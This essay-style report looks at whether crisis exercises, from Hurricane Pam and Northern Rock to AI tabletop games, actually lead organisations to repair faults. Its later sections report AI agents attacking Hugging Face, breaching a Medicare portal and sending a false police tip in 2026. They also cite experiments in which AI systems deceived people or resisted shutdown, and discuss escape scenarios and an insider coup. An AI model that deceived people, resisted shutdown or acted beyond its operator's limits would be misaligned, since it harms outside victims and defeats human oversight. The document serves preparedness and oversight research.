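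An organisation can meet each of these conditions fairly often and still leave many faults in place. If each of the four held for nine findings in ten, independently of the others, the organisation would repair 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its faults. At seven in ten, it would repair 24%. These figures are only a rough guide because the conditions tend to fail together, since a fault without an owner rarely gets a deadline.

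### Hurricane Pam

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees that would trap floodwater inside the city. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges turned away from the city at the last moment. Louisiana officials asked FEMA in 2000 for money to plan for a direct hit, and the money for a full plan arrived in March 2004, according to the Senate homeland security committee's *Hurricane Pam* (2006). Louisiana had to spend it by the end of September 2004.

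FEMA gave its contractor 53 days to mount an exercise. The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* notes that writing an emergency plan can take up to eight months, and training people to use it another six to twelve. The organisers therefore had officials write the plan during the exercise instead of beforehand.

In July 2004, more than 300 people met to work through a scenario in which a slow category 3 hurricane called Pam flooded the whole city, killed more than 60,000 people and stranded hundreds of thousands. To save money, the organisers had cut six of their 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm, which earlier studies had covered. By 6 August the contractor had compiled a 120-page draft plan.

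The work then slowed. Officials postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel, although it eventually committed more than $1.5 million to the project. The senators thought Louisiana should have considered paying the $15,000 itself.

The most serious unfinished work was arranging buses. About 100,000 people in the area had no transport of their own, and rescuers would also have to move people out of the flooded city. At a workshop in late July 2005, participants judged that they had done less than 10% of the transport planning. The city's emergency chief told them that he had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. They agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. They wrote that local, state or federal government would provide these, but did not settle which. A FEMA transport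 official had suggested 5,000 buses a day, so even this target may have been far too low.

The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August 2005. No level of government had arranged the buses when Hurricane Katrina struck two days later and killed well over 1,000 people.

Officials did use other parts of the draft. It described how boats and helicopters would drop people on the nearest dry ground, and how others would then take them to medical staging areas. Crews rescued thousands of people this way, and some reached staging areas that the planners had chosen. But many waited for days on dry ground without food or water, because there was no transport to take them further.

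State officials said the Hurricane Pam exercise had greatly improved their plan for using inbound motorway lanes for outbound traffic, and more than 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before Hurricane Katrina. The exercise was probably only partly responsible, because officials had also learned from earlier hurricanes, and evacuation before the storm was one of the topics the organisers had cut from the exercise.

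State transport officials could change the motorway plan themselves, but the buses needed an agreement between several governments, which disagreed about what they had promised. Walter Maestri, the emergency director of neighbouring Jefferson Parish, regarded Pam as a contract under which FEMA would bring water, food and ice within a few days. He told the House Select Committee that substantial help took 11 days. Scott Wells of FEMA said that Louisiana had agreed to write detailed plans in six areas and had made progress in only one. The contractor's president described the document as a guide for state and local officials to develop. The draft's rescue chapter did not specify whether state or federal agencies would transport rescued people.

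On the night shift of 28 August, FEMA staff went through the plan and found federal tasks that nobody had started. If someone had made the same check in January, when the contractor circulated the consolidated draft, agencies would have had seven months to act on the findings.

### British war games before Northern Rock

From 2004 three British authorities (the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which regulated banks) ran joint exercises on crises ranging from a cyberattack to the failure of a bank. One of the first tested their options if a major institution ran short of cash. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the authorities admitted in their report on that exercise that they had not worked out who would deal with an insolvent bank whose collapse threatened others, or how.

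In 2005 the authorities concluded that under existing law they could only let such a bank fail or bail it out. British law had no special procedure for insolvent banks, so depositors would have to wait alongside the bank's other creditors and could lose access to their savings for months.

The exercise may also have identified the bank most likely to fail. Cohen and Giles reported in *Northern Rock risk revealed in 2004* (Financial Times, 2009) that the 2004 game centred on Northern Rock and the larger lender HBOS. Northern Rock took more than 70% of its funding from other institutions and investors, against an industry average of about 50%, and the game tested what would happen if they stopped lending. Unnamed people familiar with the exercise said regulators had decided they could not force profitable, growing banks to change. Official spokespeople confirmed that the two banks were central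 to the game but said its purpose was to find weak regulatory practices.

After further exercises in December 2006 and March 2007, the authorities decided to develop a special procedure for failing banks. In May they agreed to write a consultation document. On 14 September 2007 Northern Rock announced that it had needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and customers withdrew £4.6 billion within a few days. The Treasury had to guarantee their deposits. When officials began considering nationalising the bank that month, they didn't even have a draft law that would allow it. Parliament passed a temporary law in February 2008 and a permanent one a year later.

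Unlike the problem with the buses in New Orleans, this fault was the responsibility of one body, the Treasury. It was in charge of the law and had a team of 16 officials under a senior civil servant working on financial stability. But it did not consider the work a priority while the economy was doing well, and it faced no penalty if the work slipped. Edward Leigh, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, said the weakness was evident in 2004 and that the run had caught the Treasury "flat-footed", according to The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock*.

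A better law would not have replaced the money that lenders withdrew from Northern Rock, and customers might have queued anyway. The bank could not have repaid them quickly either, because its staff closed accounts by hand and would have needed up to 12 weeks, with errors in about a quarter of cases. But the law would have given the Treasury another option. When the lender Bradford & Bingley failed in September 2008, the temporary act was in force, and the authorities nationalised its mortgages and moved its deposits to another bank over a weekend. They had also been watching the company beforehand and had recent experience, so the law does not explain all of the difference. In March 2023 the Bank of England used the permanent act to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC, also in a weekend.

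The auditors recommended that after future exercises the authorities agree on an action plan with target dates and review progress against it. In three years of exercises before the run, the authorities had not set a date for changing the law.

### How a stress test works

A stress test calculates whether a bank's capital would survive a specified economic shock. Capital is what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything it had and paid its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose money. Regulators compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones.

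Suppose a bank has $9 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the regulator requires a capital ratio of 6% after two bad years.

| | Mild recession | Severe recession |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | $9bn | $9bn |
| Earnings before losses | + $3bn | + $3bn |
| Losses on loans | − $5bn | − $7bn |
| Capital at the end | $7bn | $5bn |
| Ratio to risk-weighted assets | 7% | 5% |
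| Result | Passes | $1bn short |

A stress test's result depends on the recession the regulator imagines and on the model used to estimate the losses. The test also covers only failure through losses. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in cash and owes $30 billion to lenders who can demand it this month. If the lenders panic and demand repayment, the bank can collapse even though it passed the test.

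A stress test checks a bank's balance sheet without training its managers to make decisions under pressure or find out whom to call outside office hours, as a war game might. It is still a useful comparison because it also produces a finding that somebody has to act on, and that finding is an amount of money rather than a general complaint.

### Tests that led to repairs and tests that reassured

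In early 2009 it was unclear which American banks were solvent. The Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated the losses that the 19 largest would suffer by the end of 2010 in a recession worse than forecasters expected. On 7 May they published the results for each bank. Ten were short of capital by a total of about $75 billion.

Each of the ten had a month to produce a plan and until November to raise the money. If private investors refused, the Treasury would supply the capital and become a shareholder, which managers wanted to avoid. Nine raised the money by the deadline, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, took more public money. The ten therefore had everything they needed to fix their capital shortfalls, including a source of money.

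The test's contribution to the wider recovery is harder to judge, because the government had already put large sums into the banks and guaranteed much of their borrowing. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2010 that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. The test also assumed a fairly mild recession, with unemployment averaging 8.9% in 2009, when the real figure was 9.3%.

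Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of American mortgages, had been taking a stress test of their own since 2002. In 2008 it still showed that they had enough capital. The government took control of both that September and eventually put about $190 billion into them.

Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later examined why the test had failed. The regulator had used loans made in earlier years to estimate how often borrowers would default, and never updated the estimates as lending standards fell. It also assumed too small a fall in house prices. The regulator had to publish its model and could change it only through a slow formal process, so the companies could see exactly what the test would penalise. The test gave false confidence, as examination marks had given managers at Three Mile Island.

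In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published tests of 90 banks, which needed a capital ratio of 5% to pass. Eight failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed with 10.4%. In October the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to break it up and guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and lenders stopped renewing it as they began to doubt European governments' debts. The test did not measure whether a bank could replace its lenders. It also did not assume that any government would default, the event investors feared most. In December the Authority, using a stricter standard, told European banks to find about €115 billion by the following June. The July test had therefore greatly understated how much banks needed, and deadlines and checks cannot correct a target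 that is too low.

### Credit Suisse

After 2008 regulators also asked big banks to help prepare resolution plans, which set out how the authorities would deal with a failing bank without using public money. The Swiss plan for Credit Suisse was to wipe out the shareholders and turn the bank's special bonds into capital. The bondholders would then own the bank, which would have more than 70 billion francs of extra capital.

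Credit Suisse had a capital ratio of about 14% at the end of 2022, well above what regulators required, but years of scandals and losses had frightened its customers. They withdrew huge sums that autumn and again in March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. The Swiss regulator had the plan ready for the weekend of 18 March, but the government arranged for UBS, the country's other big bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs and guaranteed UBS against some of the losses.

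Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, a body of regulators and central banks, concluded that October that the plan had been a workable alternative. Nobody can test either claim. The authorities had an owner, a plan and the legal powers, but the decision-makers did not trust the plan enough to use it.

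Manchester's health commanders faced a smaller version of this choice in 2017, and they used a draft plan because the Socrates exercise had given them confidence in it. An exercise that made Swiss ministers choose between the plan and a sale might not have changed their minds, but it could have revealed their reluctance while there was still time to improve the plan or prepare an alternative.

Another Swiss gap was more like the one Britain had before Northern Rock. In March 2022 the government proposed a law under which the central bank could lend to a failing big bank with a state guarantee, and asked officials for a draft by mid-2023. Credit Suisse needed the money before the law was ready, so ministers used emergency powers to introduce the scheme within a few days. Officials had a deadline this time, but it fell after the crisis.

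### Lessons that keep coming back

In 2012 Elena Savoia and colleagues reviewed after-action reports that American agencies had filed after hurricanes and the 2009 influenza pandemic, and found many of the same problems in both. A year later Kevin Pollock, writing for Britain's Emergency Planning College, examined 32 reports on British disasters and emergencies since 1986. He found that poor communication, unclear roles and inadequate training recurred, and noted that there was no system to ensure that organisations learned the lessons. The inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing later made similar findings.

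These reviews exaggerate the failure to learn, though probably not by much. Poor communication and unclear roles turn up in almost any large emergency. The reports also come from different agencies, so a fault that one county fixed can appear in another that never had to deal with it. But a report that records only poor communication is part of the problem, because it gives nobody anything specific to fix.

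Interviews with 23 Iranian health managers suggest some reasons why institutions fail to act on exercise findings. In *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies* (Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025), one manager described good exercises that identified weaknesses, but the organisation ran the same exercise the next year without using the results. Others said that governments replaced managers before they could pass on what they knew, and that officials had spent an exercise budget on debts. Interviewees also said that organisations often made no plan for corrective action. These are managers' opinions about their own system, but the Treasury had similar turnover, with three successive team leaders on Northern Rock.

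Audits of FEMA show how hard it is to track corrections across organisations. In 2009 GAO found that FEMA could not be reasonably sure that participants in national exercises had corrected the faults they found. In 2014 GAO was asking for regular reports on the status of those corrections. FEMA can compile these reports, but it can't order another federal department to make the corrections. By 2020 GAO had examined real disasters and found that FEMA had finished after-action reviews for only 29% of those since January 2017. FEMA also had no formal system for tracking the improvements the reviews recommended.

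Tracking does not prove that a repair works, either. An official can mark a fault as closed after rewriting a page of the plan, unless an evaluator has to see that the correction works, as is required around nuclear plants.

### Which faults get repaired

As after the pandemic exercises, most of the quick repairs were ones that a single body could make with its own staff and budget, such as Louisiana's motorway plan. Those that required several governments or a new law usually came only after the disaster. Cost explains less than one might expect, since the missing $15,000 delayed work on a plan for a city of nearly half a million people, while American banks raised tens of billions of dollars in six months.

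Making someone responsible for a fix was not enough, as the Treasury's three years of inaction show. The banks in 2009 also had a deadline, and their managers would have been penalized for missing it, as the owner of a nuclear plant would be. Officials who postponed the bus plan or the banking law faced no penalty until the crisis came. Where nobody can impose a penalty, publishing each fault, along with who must fix it and by when, might partly substitute for one, since a minister would then have to explain a delay before the disaster rather than after it.

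Funding also needs to be arranged in advance. If the American government had published the banks' shortfalls without offering to fill them, it might have started the panic it was trying to stop. An organisation that expects an exercise to find faults can set aside part of the budget for repairs beforehand, so that they don't have to wait for another funding round.

The evidence for these conclusions is a handful of cases, most of which became known because something went wrong. Nobody has followed a large set of exercise findings to see whether those with owners, money, deadlines and outside checks get repaired more often than the rest. An agency such as FEMA could do this if it kept the necessary records. Strict enforcement also leads people to concentrate on whatever the examiner measures, a drawback that such a study might miss. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac met their capital requirement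 while the quality of their mortgages declined, so even perfect enforcement of that requirement would not have saved them.

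## AI crisis exercises from 2023 to 2026

Most AI crisis exercises have been tabletop discussions lasting a few hours. The people rehearsing choose their own scenarios, judge their own performance and decide what to do about the findings. Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners can penalise an organisation for leaving a fault in place, but AI companies have no equivalent inspectors.

### The CISA exercises and their playbook

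In June 2024 more than 50 people from American and foreign governments and technology companies spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, responding to a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the American cybersecurity agency CISA works with companies, hosted the exercise. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir sent staff, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. The FBI and the National Security Agency also took part, according to a participant from the network equipment company Cisco.

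Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to contact at each company when something went wrong, and helped the companies do the same. People who value exercises for the relationships they build would predict this benefit, though staff turnover has probably reduced it since.

CISA then held a second exercise, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Manchester's health services had similarly tested their draft distribution plan in Exercise Socrates. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It covers what companies and agencies should tell one another about an incident, and companies follow it voluntarily.

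These exercises produced a playbook, which is a more concrete result than most other AI exercises have had. But CISA has not identified which parts of the draft changed because of the second exercise, and the only published evidence about participants is the opinions of a few of them. Such opinions count as reaction, the lowest level in Kirkpatrick's scheme.

### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run dozens of shorter games under the name Infinite Potential. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect American policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to develop mainly in response to crises, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive or what it will do, and definitions of it differ. Most definitions involve AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The researchers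 use the games to find out what officials would wish they had prepared.

The method updates one that RAND developed for defence problems. A game takes two hours and runs roughly as follows.

1. Between ten and 16 people, chosen for their careers and experience, play the president's most senior security advisers. They do no preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting.
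2. In the first turn, players receive intelligence reports and public information about a crisis. An expert briefs them and answers questions. They then discuss options that their fictional staff have drafted, and recommend one to the president.
3. In the second turn, new information changes the problem, and they make another recommendation.
4. Note-takers record the discussion. After several games with different players, researchers compile the questions players struggled with, the capabilities they wanted and the plans they wished somebody had written.

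Four groups played the Robot Insurgency scenario. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later, investigators attribute it to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through computer networks worldwide and whose motive is unknown. Players wanted very different and sometimes incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they gave priority to identifying the attacker quickly. They also said the government had no plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

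Some of these results follow from the script. The designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so players were bound to want it. Similarly, Dark Winter's players ran out of vaccine because the organisers had assumed a very contagious virus. The incompatible responses are more informative because the script did not dictate them. A government that retaliates against China for something a rogue AI did could start a second crisis.

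RAND later compiled the results of 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios: one about business and civil society, two about energy (in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula), and two called Cyber Surprise and Remote Control. In all five, AGI advances faster than governments can regulate it, but not all are about losing control of an AI system. The findings are the preparations that players believed would be necessary.

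Another seven games, between June 2025 and April 2026, dealt with conflict inside the United States. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that the players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond, and noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first without clear communication with federal agencies.

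They also concluded that hostile messages succeed because recipients already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. That may be true, but the game could not test it, because no participant was a member of the public deciding what to believe, and the scenario's writers had already decided that the campaign would work.

The same limit applies to the players' belief that the government has no plan. A law student playing the secretary of defence does not know what plans the Pentagon has. Former officials are better placed to judge, although their knowledge may be out of date.

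### German, Dutch and French officials

RAND's most useful games for judging how a real government might behave were three sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

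In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has funded and publicly supported, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Ministers can put pressure on its developer, but doing so means admitting that they backed the wrong product. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download, so ministers lose the leverage they had over a single company.

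Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether the attacks qualified instead of responding to them. They could not decide what to protect first because they had no assessment of which power stations or government systems were most exposed. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. When they turned to other countries for help, negotiations moved too slowly to be useful.

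Participants in the AI crisis exercises asked for thresholds set in advance, because a cabinet facing an AI-enabled attack would first have to agree on what it was declaring. There was a similar difficulty on the night of the Manchester Arena bombing, when the duty officer did not declare a major incident, although British police already had an established declaration to use.

These players were serving officials, so they might apply what they learned to a real crisis, and they could press their own ministries to set the thresholds. Shamir and colleagues published their findings in July 2026, so there has been little time to see whether any of the three governments will act on them.

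RAND's games were mainly a way of doing research, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not training anybody. Their findings are mostly participants' opinions. The games can show which decisions confused intelligent people in a two-hour session, and perhaps which plans governments should write, but they provide no evidence that players or governments would do better next time.

### Role-play games by research groups

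Researchers, rather than governments, created some of the earliest games about advanced AI. In Intelligence Rising, players lead governments and AI companies through several years of imagined AI progress, choosing what to develop and whether to cooperate. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, who designed or ran the game, described 43 sessions. Races between players tended to make the imagined world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but then struggled to maintain them, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These are the observations of facilitators, who also decide the consequences of each action during play.

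The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, held about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, a detailed account of how AI systems might automate AI research within a few years. The group has since let others play a game based on it. The game comes closer than any other exercise here to rehearsing an AI critical period, because players must decide what to do while AI systems are speeding up their own development. One player acts for the AI systems, which gives the others something like an opposing force.

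The games and the scenario support each other less than they seem to, because the writers used the exercises to develop the scenario and later players start from its assumptions. If AI progress is slower than the scenario assumes, or the main danger is a different one, players will have practised for the wrong crisis, as British ministers did in Exercise Cygnus.

On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a game at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and a report that China might have achieved AGI. Some played the CIA or the State Department, and others played China. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one attendee, Peter Huang, who said there was "no plan, no manual" for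 any of these events. Huang doubted that anyone could write a manual covering them all, but thought the workshop was valuable as a starting point. His doubt is a fair objection to the lists of playbooks that RAND's players asked for, because a plan for each scenario would leave gaps. A plan for who decides, and on how much evidence, might avoid this problem.

Organisations can also rehearse much smaller failures. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that an organisation already uses in a high-stakes setting.

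### Drills inside AI companies

AI developers' own drills matter more than any crisis exercise in Washington, because the developers employ the staff who would have to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Outsiders know very little about these drills.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published as a draft in December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year. The drills were meant to make staff respond correctly to foreseeable emergencies by default, even under commercial pressure to do otherwise. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more specific about what to practise. The company promised to write procedures for pausing training, for security incidents involving its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and for severe vulnerabilities in released models, and to run exercises to make sure it was ready.

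Neither document required the company to publish when it held a drill, who took part or what went wrong, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had held excellent drills or none. Developers can also rewrite these frameworks whenever they choose, as both companies have since done, so a promise in one version need not appear in the next.

The most recent public evidence is Curi (2026), *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", while Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's description sounds like a tabletop exercise rather than a drill. Discussing how to halt a training run helps settle who may order it, but does not show whether the engineer on duty at night can find the right controls.

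Curi's article mainly describes a different kind of rehearsal, in which executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies privately work through the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI but would struggle to do so, partly because the economy now depends heavily on spending on AI infrastructure. Most of the effort goes into educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence whatever legislation follows.

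Companies can reasonably prepare for hearings and new laws, since politicians may write rules in a hurry after a disaster. But these sessions prepare executives to defend their companies, and would not help anybody detect a runaway agent or warn a hospital. Curi's report doesn't show that the companies neglect preparation for those tasks.

### NATO's Cyber Coalition

NATO's yearly Cyber Coalition exercise did not include AI in 2026. About 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 NATO members and five partner countries took part, according to The Irish Times (2026). For seven days they defended digital versions of their own countries' networks against NATO hackers, who tried to steal data, cut off power and disrupt satellite communications. About 200 organisers worked from Tallinn, Estonia, while most players connected from home.

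This exercise was much more demanding than a two-hour discussion. Players had an opponent, their actions had immediate consequences, and a shared map showed whose simulated power grid was still running. Sandra Murphy of the Irish Defence Forces said one of Ireland's two teams lost its grid for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering it. The length of the outage measures performance rather than opinion, although Murphy was describing her own side. Ireland's electricity company sent 18 people, its largest group so far, so those practising included the staff who would have to restore real power.

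Alan Sewell, one of the lead planners, said, "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise." Planners were wary of the security and ethical problems of using it on the range. The omission matters mostly because of speed. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a NATO assistant secretary general, said attackers who might once have taken years to exploit a newly found weakness could now need only hours or minutes. Teams that practise against human hackers learn to work at a human pace. RAND's players had even more time, with a week between the two turns of the Robot Insurgency game.

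### The October 2026 key practices

On 16 October 2026 CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, published the first US federal guidance on what developers should do when their own AI agents misbehave during training or testing. The document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term therefore doesn't limit the guidance to future systems.

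NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The ten practices are voluntary and range from preparation to public reporting. The second is that developers should "run drills and simulations" that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.

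The agencies are right to include reporting, because organisers often end an exercise once the simulated danger is over. But they do not specify how often to hold drills, who should take part or whether independent observers should attend, so a developer could satisfy this practice with one afternoon's discussion. A nuclear plant, by contrast, must hold a joint exercise every two years in front of federal evaluators.

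The agencies also ask developers to set criteria for recognising an incident and scoring its severity. European officials lacked such a threshold. The agencies left a common severity scale for future work, and until there is one, each company will decide for itself what is serious enough to report.

The guidance on recovery is stronger. Before restarting an agent, a developer should check that its monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work and that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. The developer should then record its reasons for restarting and the remaining risk, and prepare an after-action report, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

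Replaying an incident is the closest equivalent in AI to the demonstration that FEMA requires after a serious finding. But a replay repeats one recorded sequence of actions, and AI agents do not always behave the same way twice, so an agent that met the new control might try something else. A replay also tests only the software. If the right person received an alert in the original incident and ignored it, a replay would not show whether they would respond to the next one.

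The definition of a control incident excludes cases in which an outsider manipulated the agent, for example through hidden instructions in a web page. Staff who see an agent misbehaving will not know at first whether this has happened. RAND's players had the same difficulty identifying the cause, so a drill that tells staff the cause at the start would leave out one of the harder parts of responding.

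A National Law Review article predicts that courts will come to use the voluntary practices as the standard for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If so, companies would have a financial reason to hold drills. But the article also advises companies to prepare after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to protect them from disclosure. A company that does this may still learn from its mistakes, but others may find it harder to learn from them.

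At a NIST workshop in May 2026, participants warned that automated attacks and AI agent failures might develop faster than people can respond. NIST intends to set up a group of specialists who could use tabletop exercises to find gaps in its guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Response times in the 2026 incidents

Several developers had to respond to real incidents before the agencies published their guidance. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and suspected there had been more than 80. About half of the disclosed incidents reached somebody outside the company involved. His firm sells security services, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but the delays he lists in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What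 about the victims?* are specific enough to check. The table combines these delays with dates from OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and from Fortune's coverage of it, both from August 2026.

| Incident | Known times |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. |
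| A breach of the Australian government's Medicare portal | OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia | The model sent it on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days, until about 28 September. |
| A breach by Google's Gemini | It happened in May, and Google took about four months to confirm it. |

Hugging Face announced the attack against it four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. OpenAI reached that conclusion a week after the attack ended, which was how long the fictional investigators in Robot Insurgency took. The Medicare figure is harder to interpret without knowing when OpenAI discovered the breach. If the company took 80 days to notice and four to notify the Australian government, it needs better monitoring. If it noticed within days and spent the rest of the time deciding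 whom to tell, a notification drill would have been more useful.

An American nuclear plant has half an hour to classify an emergency and notify the authorities. The comparison is harsh on AI developers, because plant operators have gauges showing the state of their own reactor, while a developer may have to find out what its agent did on someone else's computer. Developers can still rehearse notification against a clock, and they need the authorities' phone number beforehand.

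Nobody appears to have credited an earlier exercise with any part of these responses, or to have examined whether one would have made them faster. OpenAI had taken part in the CISA exercise two years earlier. CISA wanted to explore incidents involving organisations' AI-enabled systems and to help companies and the government share information about them. Its partners were mainly concerned with attackers who might target AI systems or use them as tools. In the 2026 incidents, the AI agents themselves caused the problems, and several of the victims were organisations that had not helped develop them. Australia's Medicare administrators would have had little reason to attend an exercise for AI developers, and the October guidance is not mainly addressed to organisations like theirs.

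## What the record implies for rehearsing an AI critical period

Exercises have improved real responses most clearly when people practised a defined task, saw at once whether they had got it right, practised again before they forgot, and were still in their jobs when the emergency came. Organisations fixed the faults that exercises exposed if an outsider could insist on repairs. An AI critical period would meet these conditions for some of the work, but not for the decisions that matter most.

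### How far the conditions hold

Some of the tasks are well defined. An engineer ordered to stop a training run can find out within minutes whether it has stopped. Learning when to give that order is much harder. If a company pauses and no disaster follows, nobody will know whether the pause prevented one, so executives could make the same mistake several times without noticing.

Recent practice is the easiest condition to meet, because a company can hold a drill at any time. But nobody knows when the period will start, so the drills may have to continue for years. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that systems that monitor for danger decay into occasional check-ins unless somebody keeps funding their staff and data. Drills would probably become infrequent too after a quiet year.

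The condition furthest from being met is that somebody can insist on repairs. No inspector has that power over American developers. Mengesha explains that developers are unlikely to bind themselves because everyone benefits when a developer is ready for a crisis, but the developer alone pays for standby staff and delayed products. Vague commitments also give managers more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

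Turnover is also a problem. RAND's four Robot Insurgency games had 50 players in all, according to figures from Smith and colleagues. Seventeen were current or former officials, and only seven of those had held the most senior posts. This mix suited the researchers, who wanted a wide range of opinions, but few of the players are likely to be advising a president when a real crisis comes.

### What staff can drill and what leaders can only discuss

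At least four actions in an AI emergency are definite enough to drill.

| Action | How staff could practise it | What an observer would time |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run | The engineer on duty halts a small run on the company's real systems | Until the last machine stops |
| Revoking access | Security staff withdraw every key and tool that one AI agent holds | Until the agent can no longer reach anything outside its own machine |
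| Notifying a government | The duty manager telephones the real contact with a message marked as an exercise | Until an official with authority repeats the message back |
| Convening the people who decide | Someone calls them at 3 am, with one of them deliberately unreachable | Until enough of them are on the line to make a decision |

Revoking access works because a developer can limit an AI system without changing the model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on such limits, including limits on the resources a system can reach and the permissions it has. A drill would show whether security staff have a complete list of both.

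Shutting down an AI system can be difficult. Gruetzemacher (2026), who helps run the game Intelligence Rising, cites experiments in which AI systems deceived people or resisted shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent at a startup, but gives no details. An observer should therefore confirm the shutdown from power use or network traffic rather than from an indicator light like the one that misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

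A company can practise shutting down its own systems. Some members of both parties in Congress support a compulsory kill switch for advanced AI, but experts doubt that anybody could turn off all AI systems, according to Curi. RAND's players wanted to shut down only the most dangerous robots and control systems, but found that they did not know which those were or whether the government could do it. Those systems would have to be identified before anyone could rehearse shutting them down.

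Leaders cannot drill the decision to pause development, because there is no agreed right answer to practise. They can still use a discussion to settle who decides, who stands in if that person is unavailable, and what evidence is enough to justify a pause. A company might agree, for example, that its head of security can stop any run for 24 hours without anyone else's approval, and that a longer pause needs the board's approval.

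Drills could worsen the problem of whom to trust with a dangerous model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a future American-led project write detailed plans for several crises, including a pause in training, a threat of war from a nuclear-armed rival, and an internal coup by the few people who control the most powerful systems. Such a coup would be easier if staff had practised handing over access whenever a senior person demanded it. Some drills should therefore include an improper order that staff ought to refuse.

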